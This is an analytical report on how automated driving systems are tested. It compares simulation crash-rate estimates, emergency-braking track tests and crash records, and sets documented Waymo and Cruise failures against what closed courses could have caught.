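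The comparison with human drivers is inexact. The researchers' lowest severity level covers impacts at under 5 mph, many of which people would never report, whereas the human rate comes from crash records. Kalra and Paddock give an estimate of total US crashes, including unreported ones, that is about twice the reported number. Using that estimate, Autoware's crash rate would be about 500 times that of a human driver instead of 1,000 times. But the comparison also favours Autoware in one respect, because it drove only in daylight and good weather, while the human figure presumably includes nights and winters.

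None of this changes the result for Autoware, whose estimated crash rate is so far above the human one that it would still be higher if the estimate were off by a factor of ten or more. A commercial ADS with a crash rate near the human one would be much harder to judge, because an error of a factor of two could reverse the result.

### Where the estimate can go wrong

The estimated crash rate is accurate only if the natural frequencies in the formula are accurate. In the red-light example, if drivers ran the light on 1 trip in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the true crash rate would be ten times the estimate. Running more trips would narrow the margin of error but would not correct this mistake.

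In the Michigan simulation, the frequencies depend on how often the simulated drivers make mistakes. Liu and colleagues started with a national study of crash causes, in which failures to notice something accounted for 41% of crashes and bad decisions for 33%. They then adjusted the probability of each kind of mistake, at most doubling or halving it each round, until the simulated crashes resembled the recorded ones. The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records, and the mix of crash types and locations was close to Ann Arbor's.

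That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers tuned the simulation to Michigan's 2016–2021 crash data and then compared it with the same data. The match shows that the tuning worked, but not that the simulation can predict crashes. Tuning it on one city and predicting the crashes in another would be a tougher test. Michigan's statewide crash rate is also a questionable target, because it presumably includes long stretches of highway with few junctions, whereas Mcity has many junctions and roundabouts on a small site. If simulated drivers at Mcity crash no more often per mile than the state average, they may be more careful at each junction than real drivers are, and the test would then understate the danger to an ADS.

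Liu (2023) warned in the presentation *Safety Assessment for Highly Automated Vehicles* that an unrealistic traffic simulator could underestimate an automated driving system's accident rate, or train it to yield too aggressively at roundabouts. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) tries to make simulated dangerous moments more lifelike with CrashSim, a program that looks up real crashes resembling the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users.

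*Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) also draws on human crashes. In 1,000 simulated runs per method in one-way traffic, its collision rates were 7.9% to 20%, compared with 1.7% to 4.5% for an existing method. With more collisions per run, developers find faults faster. But they can't calculate an on-road crash rate from these collisions without working out how often each situation occurs in traffic.

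The omission of perception is more serious. Autoware received the true positions of the other vehicles, so its 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles include none caused by detection failures. That figure is at best an estimate for the planning software. Simply adding a detection error rate afterwards wouldn't make it an estimate for the whole system, because rain, darkness or a large vehicle blocking the view can cause detection errors at the same moments that they make driving harder.

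The program that picks the dangerous manoeuvres has no access to the inner workings of the ADS, so it uses a model of a human driver to predict which manoeuvres would cause a crash. If an ADS has trouble with a manoeuvre that people handle easily, the program will not make that manoeuvre more common. For a fault of that kind, 3,500 weighted laps provide no more evidence than 3,500 ordinary ones. By the 3/n rule, completing them without a crash would show only that the fault causes a crash less than about once every 1,200 laps.

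Even when such a fault appears, it may not be counted, because Liu and colleagues excluded laps in which the ADS behaved abnormally, for example by getting stuck on the route. That is reasonable when counting crashes in a working simulation, but a car that stops in a roundabout endangers the traffic behind it. The background traffic they describe also appears to consist only of vehicles. If so, Autoware's crash rate doesn't cover the kind of situation that led to its 26 failures with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and its real rate on a street with pedestrians would be higher still.

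A hazard that nobody put into the simulator has a probability of zero there, and weighting the results cannot correct for its absence. A simulated car will never meet a fallen power line, one of the examples Sivak and Schoettle gave in 2015, unless a programmer thinks to include one. A car driven a million miles on public roads may not meet one either, but it will meet whatever is on those roads, as often as it occurs there.

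## Whether track results predict crashes on the road

Automatic emergency braking, which brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver hasn't reacted, has been on sale and in standardised track tests long enough for researchers to compare the test results with crash records. The tests and the records agree fairly well on which situations the systems handle badly, but success in the tests is a much poorer guide to how many crashes the systems prevent.

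### Measuring a feature's effect on crashes

Cars that have a feature differ from cars that don't in age, price, drivers and mileage, so a simple comparison of their crash rates doesn't isolate the feature's effect. One solution is to take models on which the feature was optional and compare crashes per insured vehicle year for cars with and without it, adjusting for the drivers' age and sex. This method doesn't account for how far each car was driven, or how much of that driving was at night.

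Another method, quasi-induced exposure, replaces mileage with a type of crash that the feature shouldn't affect, usually being hit from behind. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025) applied it to Swedish accident records. Cars that brake automatically for pedestrians had hit 438 pedestrians, and other drivers had run into the back of 1,361 such cars, a ratio of 0.32. For cars without the feature, the numbers were 1,690 and 4,206, a ratio of 0.40. The first ratio is 20% lower, which gives an estimated 20% reduction in pedestrian crashes, plus or minus about ten percentage points.

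The method would exaggerate the benefit if automatic braking made cars stop so abruptly that more drivers ran into them. The Swedish figure is also a plain ratio, without the adjustments for drivers and model years that American researchers make.

### How many crashes automatic braking prevents

The largest recent study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. It linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers to police crash reports from 16 states. Using quasi-induced exposure, it estimated that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49.1%, and those with a fatal or serious injury by 41.8%.

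Pedestrians benefit much less. PARTS estimated that braking systems designed to detect them reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5%, with a 95% range of 3.6% to 13.2%.

An earlier IIHS study, *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022), found a larger effect. Cicchino used police reports from 18 states to compare 2017 to 2020 models that were sold both with and without the feature. Cars with it had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year, and a second method, quasi-induced exposure, gave a reduction of 25%. For crashes that injured a pedestrian, the two methods gave reductions of 30% and 29%, respectively.

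PARTS's estimate is more precise because it is based on about 17,000 crashes, compared with Cicchino's 1,483. But Cicchino compared similar cars, whereas PARTS had to adjust statistically for differences between models. Her figures may include some benefit from better lighting, because most of the cars with automatic braking also had automatic high beams and most of those without it did not. Both American studies and the Swedish one still found a much smaller benefit for pedestrians than PARTS found for rear-end crashes.

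The percentage also depends on which crashes researchers count. According to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026), the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses insurance claims, found that basic automatic braking reduced property damage claims by 13%. These claims include many collisions that forward braking can't prevent, such as when a driver reverses into another car.

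### Where the track and the road agree

Cicchino also broke down her results by lighting, speed limit and manoeuvre. IIHS and HLDI give the full figures in their *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), in which they asked NHTSA to require pedestrian braking that works in the dark.

| Condition | Estimated change in the odds of a pedestrian crash | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% | −49% to −9% |
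| Dawn, dusk, or dark with street lighting | −33% | −56% to +1% |
| Dark without street lighting | +32% | −25% to +133% |
| Speed limit of 25 mph or less | −32% | −55% to +2% |
| Speed limit of 30 to 35 mph | −34% | −54% to −5% |
| Speed limit of 50 mph or more | +32% | −30% to +150% |
| Car not turning | −34% | −49% to −13% |
| Car turning | +10% | −29% to +68% |

Cicchino found no sign of a benefit on unlit roads, on fast roads or in turns. The increases there are well within the range of chance, so they don't show that the feature causes crashes. When she left out all three conditions, the reduction in pedestrian crashes rose to between 45% and 49%.

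The conditions in which the systems showed a benefit closely resemble those of IIHS's track test at the time. That test took place in daylight, at 20 to 60 km/h (12 to 37 mph), with pedestrians crossing the car's path or standing in it. The match is good evidence that the test measured real-world performance, though it may also have arisen partly because manufacturers designed their systems for the test conditions.

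Track tests also exposed the weaknesses before the crash records did. Cicchino noted that AAA found in 2019 that pedestrian braking had difficulty in the dark and in turns. In 2022 IIHS repeated its daytime test in full darkness with eight small SUVs. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that performance generally fell enough to lower a car's rating from "superior", the highest, to the middle rating with high beams and the lowest with low beams. The exception was a Volkswagen that relied on radar alone. It did as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight performance was the worst of the eight.

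IIHS introduced a night test that August. Only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) says that more than half got the lowest rating or no credit. The daytime test had therefore given buyers no warning of a serious weakness, but a track test run in the dark could measure it.

Rear-end crashes show a similar pattern. IIHS's original test used only a dummy car as the target. An IIHS study of more than 160,000 crashes, reported by Heavy Duty Trucking, found that front crash prevention systems reduced rear-end crashes with other cars by 53%, but those with motorcycles by only 41% and those with medium and heavy trucks by 38%. Detection failures may be one reason. In Euro NCAP track tests, cars detected the standard dummy car every time but sometimes missed real trailers and roadworks vehicles, according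 to Fleet.ie's *Euro NCAP reveals fatal flaws in trailer underrun safety*. Euro NCAP attributes the failures to some older systems.

A small change in a test scenario can change the result, even for new cars. Automotive Fleet reported in November 2026 that AAA had tested four 2026 models at a junction. Their automatic braking prevented the collisions in the standardised scenarios, but three of the four cars crashed when another vehicle turned into their path.

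The Swedish results match the pattern less closely. Amin and colleagues found that pedestrian braking reduced crashes by about 34% at junctions but only 11% on straight roads. In darkness, they estimated a 17% reduction. The 11% and 17% figures could both be due to chance. They didn't separate lit roads from unlit ones, so their result for darkness doesn't contradict Cicchino's.

### Whether a better score means fewer crashes

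All of these studies compare cars that have a feature with cars that don't. For automatic braking, none of them shows whether cars with higher track scores crash less than cars with lower ones, which anyone who wants to use a track score as a pass mark needs to know.

The best evidence about scores concerns injuries. Strandroth's *The Correlation Between Pedestrian Injury Severity in Real-Life Crashes and Euro NCAP* compared cars' pedestrian scores, which reflected how much harm the front of the car would do to a person, with the injuries of pedestrians those cars had hit in Sweden. On roads with limits up to 50 km/h, pedestrians hit by two-star cars had a 17% lower average risk of permanent impairment than those hit by one-star cars. For more severe impairment, the difference was 38%. The test therefore distinguished better cars from worse ones in real crashes, but it measured the design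 of the bonnet and bumper, not driving decisions.

Early results may be unreliable. Strandroth, Sternlund and colleagues suggested in *Correlation Between Euro NCAP Pedestrian Test Results and Injury Severity* that cars with automatic pedestrian braking might be involved in 60% to 70% fewer crashes than expected. The 2025 study from the same country put the reduction at 20%.

Headlight tests are a closer parallel, because their track scores are related to how often cars crash. IIHS measures how far a car's headlights illuminate the road on a straight and on four curves. IIHS and HLDI cite 2021 research by Matthew Brumbelow of IIHS, which found that cars with better visibility ratings had fewer pedestrian crashes at night. But lighting is a simple physical quantity, and is much easier to measure fully on a track than an ADS's judgement.

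A similar study of braking scores would be difficult for two reasons. First, scores can only predict differences in crash rates if they vary. Carrier Management (2024) reports that by the time IIHS dropped its first rear-end test, at 12 and 25 mph, at the end of 2022, every vehicle tested was getting the top rating. Second, PARTS has the crash data to compare models, but it groups models together so that nobody can identify a manufacturer's results, which prevents outsiders from matching those results to test scores.

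### Why the benefit is smaller on the road

Amin and colleagues contrast their 20% with an earlier estimate that pedestrian braking would reduce the risk of serious injury by 83% to 87%. They conclude that the tests used by regulators and rating bodies don't seem valid for real situations. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because the earlier figure came from a study of what an optimally designed system could achieve, not from track scores, and it concerned serious injuries rather than all collisions. The evidence does show that the earlier forecasts were far too optimistic. *Evidence for the Crash Avoidance Effectiveness of Intelligent and Connected Vehicle Technologies*, a review, found a similar but smaller gap for automatic braking in general, with reductions of 40% to 72% in simulations and 27% to 46% in crash statistics.

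The gap exists partly because drivers avoid most of the easy collisions themselves. Suppose pedestrians step out in front of cars 1,000 times, 900 times in good light and 100 times in the dark, and drivers hit two of them in good light and eight in the dark. A braking system that always works in good light and never in the dark would prevent a collision in 90% of these encounters on a track, where the driver deliberately does nothing. On the road, it would prevent two of the ten crashes.

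Bad road surfaces probably reduce the benefit too. *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (PARTS, 2026) found that on dry roads, cars with automatic braking made up 20.6% of the cars that hit the one ahead and 38.2% of those hit from behind. On ice or frost, the shares were 30.5% and 36.0%. These unadjusted figures imply that the feature reduced rear-end crashes by 58% on dry roads but only 22% on ice or frost. PARTS suggests that poor grip or sensor limits may be the reason, but warns that it measured only an association, which regional differences may partly explain. Dirt on a sensor might have a similar effect, but PARTS had no data on that.

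Some drivers also switch features off. PARTS knew only which features each car had when it left the factory, so its estimates include cars whose owners had disabled them. If a system would prevent half of the relevant crashes and a tenth of owners had switched it off, the measured reduction would be 45%. The reduction would fall to the 8.5% that PARTS found for pedestrians only if 83% of owners had switched the system off, so disabled systems are unlikely to be the main explanation.

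A system can also brake too rarely, because manufacturers want to avoid false alarms that annoy drivers. Amin and colleagues found that pedestrians and cyclists suffered equally severe injuries whether or not the car that hit them had automatic braking. They suggest that the systems either prevented the collision or didn't brake at all. If so, the systems usually failed by not responding, and stronger braking would not have helped.

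### Whether ratings made cars better

Even if a test can't predict a model's crash rate, it can make roads safer by pushing manufacturers to improve. In 2019, IIHS began requiring a good result in its daytime pedestrian test for its safety awards. At the time, three in five of the vehicles it tested offered automatic braking for pedestrians, and one in five earned the top rating. Two years later, IIHS found the feature on nearly nine in ten models, and nearly half of the systems it tested earned the top rating.

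The same thing happened when IIHS replaced its rear-end test with one at 31 to 43 mph that added a motorcycle and a semitrailer. Of the first ten vehicles tested, all small SUVs, only three did well in April 2024. Less than a year later, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). By March 2026, the share among that year's models was over 77% (IIHS, 2026). In AAA's tests, cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*.

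Crash records show a smaller improvement. PARTS estimated that automatic braking prevented 45.5% of rear-end crashes in models from 2015 to 2017 and 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023. The newer systems also appeared to prevent more pedestrian crashes, but the difference could have been chance. These models are too old to show the effect of the latest tests, and manufacturers might have improved their sensors without any ratings. Still, the ratings probably contributed, especially to how quickly manufacturers added automatic braking to more cars.

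### What carries over to a self-driving vehicle

Good results in one set of conditions are weak evidence of how an ADS will perform in others. A course that tests only daylight crossings can't support a claim about unlit roads. This applies at least as strongly to an ADS as to driver assistance, because the consequences of a failure are worse. If automatic braking misses a pedestrian in the dark, the car is about as safe as one without the feature, because an attentive driver may still stop. With an ADS, there is no driver to brake if the system misses the pedestrian.

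The 49.1% and 8.5% figures don't apply to an ADS, because they measure what a feature adds to a human driver, and an ADS replaces the driver. Researchers also have no otherwise identical model without the ADS to compare it with, so they have to use human drivers on the same roads or another ADS.

An ADS also affects how often it meets dangerous situations. With automatic braking, the driver chooses the speed, the route and whether to go out in snow, and track testers can reasonably treat those choices as fixed. An ADS makes many of them itself, and its operator makes the rest. Suppose one ADS fails 2% of pedestrian tests on the track but drives so cautiously that it meets a similar situation on the road once every 10,000 miles. Another fails 1% but meets one every 1,000 miles. The first would have two crashes per million miles and the second would have ten, although the second has the better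 track score.

No published study seems to have compared ADSs' closed-course scores with their crash records. The data for such a study barely exist, since few companies' vehicles have public track results, and Waymo's touched no target in the tests that Schnelle and colleagues describe. A useful study would test several ADSs in the same hard scenarios, by day and night, and then compare their crashes per mile in the same city. It would also check whether the vehicles that did worst in staged pedestrian tests later hit more pedestrians on the road.

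Such a study would need large fleets. If one ADS had three crashes per million miles, about the human rate in Michigan, and another had half as many, each would have to drive about 15 million miles to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing pedestrian crashes, which are rarer, would take many more miles, and the companies would probably update their software several times during the study.

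## Failures in real traffic and whether a course could have caught them

No study compares track scores with crash records, so the best evidence about self-driving vehicles comes from individual failures. Nearly all the well-documented failures involve Waymo, which has by far the largest American fleet and so the most chances to fail in public. Its prominence in these cases therefore doesn't mean its cars are worse than its rivals'. The cases also can't show how often courses work, because a fault that a company finds on a track and fixes never makes the news.

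| Kind of failure | Cases | What a course would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards any good course would include | A child running from behind a parked vehicle; closed freeway lanes | Standard equipment, with enough variation in layout and distance |
| Hazards easy to stage once known | A school bus that stays stopped; a person under the car; a flooded road; police directing traffic | Somebody to think of the hazard first |
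| Failures that need a city | Hundreds of stalled cars; overloaded remote staff; blocked emergency crews | More vehicles, streets and staff than a course has |

### Hazards any good course would include

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo with no safety driver hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), this happened during drop-off time within two blocks of an elementary school, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

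A child running out from behind an obstruction is a common scenario in track tests, and ANCAP's protocol includes it. Waymo's vehicle avoided the dummy in a similar test that the company ran itself, so a rule requiring vehicles to pass such a test might not have prevented this crash.

Speed probably mattered more than reactions. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that brakes from 17 mph to 6 mph could have stopped in the same distance from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. If the child had appeared at the same distance, driving about 1 mph slower would have been just enough to avoid the collision.

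NHTSA is investigating whether the car showed appropriate caution near a school at that hour, including whether it kept to the speed limit. A course could test this only with a crossing guard, several child dummies on the pavement, and a score for how much the car slows before anyone runs out. The Michigan method would miss this early slowing because it moves the pedestrian closer when the car is slower.

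Failures at closed freeway lanes make a stronger case for compulsory testing. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. The following April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said its software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The company restricted freeway driving, began updating the software in mid-June and started returning to freeways on June 25.

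The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo changed the software again on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three cars entered lanes closed off by cones three days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, and the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Its second recall over closed lanes covered 4,488 vehicles and had no final remedy at the end of November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these 11 incidents.

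Roadworks are a well-known hazard, since the Beijing list, the Dongchedi test and Saripalli's proposal all include them. TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* likewise notes that construction zones are a daily feature of American freeways. A regulator could reasonably have required Waymo to handle a closed lane on a track before carrying passengers on freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the DMV now wants similar evidence before it lifts the ban, including proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

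But Waymo's process for entering new cities already includes closed-course trials (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), so a compulsory course would have helped only if it was better than those. A plain row of cones might not have exposed the fault, because one of Waymo's explanations involves a second hazard. Testers would have to close a lane and also give the car a reason to enter it, such as a stopped vehicle in the lane that remains open.

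The layout of a closure also seems to matter a great deal, because all 13 spring incidents happened on three days, and cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. A course would probably have caught the fault within a few runs if it had reproduced one of those closures, but might never have caught it with the cones arranged differently.

### Hazards that are easy to stage once known

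Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and to stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars in Austin slowed or stopped for buses and then drove on too early. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced this to a feature that keeps its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The problem began with a software release dated August 20, which changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and made the car drive on.

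None of Michigan's 14 scenarios includes a school bus, though such a scenario would be easy to stage with a real bus in a car park. Testers would need to keep the bus waiting with its lights flashing and check that the car stayed stopped, because the faulty software could have passed every run that ended once the car had stopped. By Waymo's account, a car tested in July would have passed even this test, so only a retest after the August release could have caught the fault.

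That account may be incomplete. Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025, which suggests that at least one came before the August release.

Waymo installed its fix between November 5 and 17, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. In a November letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had written on November 5 that the updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that hadn't received the update yet. In one of the five, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

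*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) describes how the district then helped Waymo stage the hazard in trials at a district car park in early December. Waymo brought two cars, and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers and followed Waymo's requests for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transport director, said two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total had reached 24.

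This comes close to a direct test of whether a closed course can replace experience on the road, and the result is discouraging, but the evidence is weak. The trials were short and meant for trying out software, and no pass mark or results were published. At an illustrative ten minutes a run, two cars could complete 48 runs in four hours. Even if all 48 were independent and successful, the 3/n rule would only rule out failure rates above about 6%. A car park also lacks much of what surrounds a bus on a busy street, such as other drivers who ignore the stop arm.

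No test of the car alone could have revealed the cause of one of the later violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus on January 12, in clear weather and daylight. The car then sent a prompt to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A fair test would therefore have to include the remote staff, working as they normally do.

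Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Austin's cameras now record a little over 7,000 violations a year by all drivers, so Waymo's 24 are a tiny share, but we can't tell whose rate is higher without mileage for both groups. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 because most of the known incidents had happened after the remedy. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

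On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Cruise said in its recall report that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and responded by moving the car out of traffic. The company estimated that without a fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

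A tester would be unlikely to think of one car throwing a person in front of another, but what happens after the second car hits the person is much easier to stage. Tests such as ANCAP's measure whether the car avoids the dummy or how fast it hits it, so what the car does after the impact doesn't affect the result. An ADS test could continue after the impact and fail any vehicle that drives off while the dummy is underneath it or out of sight. This would need a dummy that can safely end up under a car. It would also need several points of impact, because Cruise's software misjudged where the collision had occurred.

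Other hazards were known but missing from the courses. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going, although the water was too deep to cross. Sivak and Schoettle had warned about flooded roads 11 years earlier, yet neither the Michigan scenarios nor ANCAP's include one. A shallow basin on a track would be enough to check whether a car stops, provided its software treats any water of uncertain depth as impassable. Waymo's interim remedy, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), was to keep its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding, which in effect narrowed the ODD instead of making the cars able to handle the hazard.

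Police directing traffic create a similar difficulty. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that another recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions at a junction before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Saripalli's proposed test included officers who contradict the traffic lights, but people are more likely to think of a briefly hidden officer after a collision than before one. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, suggests other variations, such as a person who isn't an officer waving a car through a red light, or a police diversion that leads a robotaxi onto a highway it isn't allowed to use.

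Hogan also explains the "traffic break", in which highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. On November 6, 2026, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass one. Testers could stage this in a morning on a track with several lanes and a few patrol cars, but developers elsewhere may not have known the test was necessary.

Courses will always lag behind hazards like these, but they can still help the next company. It could test its robotaxi on a track with a waiting school bus, a flooded lane and a vanishing officer before the car meets any of them in traffic. Regulators would have to publish more than they do now to make this possible. Waymo's recall reports describe each fault in general terms but omit the distances, speeds and cone positions that a tester would need to recreate it.

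### Failures that need a city

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that the company eventually suspended its service. That count may include some cars more than once, since it is about half of Waymo's nationwide fleet, which was 3,067 vehicles in the December recall. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars obstructed emergency crews, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

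Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that the fleet handled 7,000 of them on the day of the power failure. But the cars occasionally sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to proceed. With so many lights out at once, the requests arrived faster than the workers could answer them.

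A made-up example shows why testing one car would not reveal this. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars in a city and 40 remote workers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can answer 80 a minute. If each car normally asks for help every 20 minutes, the staff receive 50 requests a minute and hardly any car has to wait. Now suppose that in a power cut, each car asks again after five minutes of driving. The cars could then send up to 200 requests a minute, which is more than the staff can answer. A queue grows until only 400 cars are moving at any moment, because 400 cars send 80 requests a minute. The other 600 are stopped, and each waits about seven and a half minutes, whereas a single car on a track, with the same software and the same staff, would get its answer in 30 seconds.

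Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate, because the software determines how often cars send requests for help. Waymo has since adjusted both its driving system and its emergency procedures.

The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes. An earthquake or a large fire could do the same while ambulances and evacuating residents need the streets. A course can stage parts of such an event. Mcity could switch off its traffic lights, cut one car's data link and send a fire engine behind it, and a car that froze would fail the test. But the course could not show what happens when hundreds of cars freeze at once, or how long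 a fire crew waits for somebody to answer the company's hotline.

Some of this can be tested without a track or a public road. A regulator could send remote staff thousands of simulated requests and measure how long the answers take, or have the company clear a set number of immobilised cars during a drill with the fire department. The regulator would need information that companies don't like to share. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how many vehicles it has for each remote operator.

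Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that city officials had already documented dozens of cases of self-driving cars stopping and obstructing traffic before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023. Those were mostly separate incidents, whereas the 2025 power outage stopped much of a far larger fleet at once.

### Why road driving missed them too

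Years of public driving had also failed to expose these faults, so it would be unfair to count them only against closed courses. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week. Most of those miles came before the August software release, so they could not have revealed a fault that the release introduced.

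Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to that fault between September 25 and November 14. At two million miles a week, this is roughly one citation every 1.2 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year would average less than one citation a year. By the 3/n rule, it would need about three and a half years to have a 95% chance of at least one. The fault was probably more common than the citations, which cover only the violations that someone recorded. A closed-course test in which a bus stayed stopped might have found the fault in an afternoon, if the testers had included the right conditions.

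Driving at scale, with people and equipment watching for mistakes, exposed most of these faults. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first school bus event on September 22, 2025, but much of the later evidence came from cameras that Austin's schools had installed in 2024 to catch human drivers. Such independent evidence is important because companies don't always report fully. In its first crash reports to NHTSA, Cruise didn't mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

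The freeway fault lasted longer because Waymo's fixes kept failing in conditions it had not reproduced. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways, but with trained specialists behind the wheel.

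## How on-road testing works and what risk it carries

By putting specialists back behind the wheel, Waymo has returned its freeway programme to development driving.

### From the road to the simulator and back

Suppose a test car brakes late for a cyclist swerving round a parked van, and the safety driver takes over. The car has recorded its sensor data, so engineers can replay the moment through the software and look for the mistake. They also simulate the scene and vary it, for example by making the cyclist faster or adding an oncoming car. After changing the software, they test it on these variants, and on older scenes to check that nothing else has got worse. Safety drivers then take the new version back on the road to find any remaining mistakes.

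Chris Urmson, head of the self-driving company Aurora and a former director of Google's project, described a loop like this at an NHTSA panel in June 2020. According to Reason Foundation's *The Critical Role of On-Road Testing for Automated Vehicle Development*, he said it made development dramatically more efficient than using only simulators and closed courses. Chris Gerdes of Stanford added that researchers won't know how wrong their models are without driving on public roads. Urmson's company depended on access to public roads, and the article gives no figures for the efficiency gain. The argument is still plausible, because a simulator can turn one swerving cyclist into thousands of test cases only after someone has recorded or thought of the swerve.

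Urmson's loop starts with recordings from cars that people drive, which add no risk beyond that of ordinary driving. The extra risk comes when the ADS takes control. Brad Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018) explains why recordings aren't enough. Developers can compare the software's decision at any moment with the human driver's, but if the software would have steered left where the person went straight, the recording no longer shows what the sensors would have detected next. A simulator can generate the missing sensor data, although Templeton thought it almost impossible to simulate radar well, and sensor models are still imperfect.

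Others argue that developers should practise dangerous situations in simulation, where nobody gets hurt. Philip Koopman wrote in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019) that simulation makes each extra mile cheaper, lets developers run far more miles, and puts the public at less risk. He considered it generally preferable to road driving for field testing, but warned that even with a highly accurate simulator, developers still have to work out which situations to simulate.

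Urmson and Koopman therefore disagree less than it first appears, since both want much of the testing done in simulation and neither thinks simulation can reproduce every hazard. It is harder to decide how good an ADS should be before it goes on the road. John Simpson of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, writing in Automotive Testing Technology International in 2018, complained that companies were turning the public into "human guinea pigs". But even he accepted road testing if a test driver could take over and the company was fully open about its programme.

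### How much risk a safety driver removes

Suppose an ADS makes one serious error every 10,000 miles, and its safety driver fails to correct one error in 100. If the two failures are independent, the chance of an uncorrected error in a given mile is 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million.

Even if every uncorrected error ended in a crash, the test car would cause about half as many crashes per mile as an average human driver. Waymo calculates from national figures for 2022 that Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. One driver's mistake usually starts a crash, so the number of crashes is a closer comparison than the number of vehicles.

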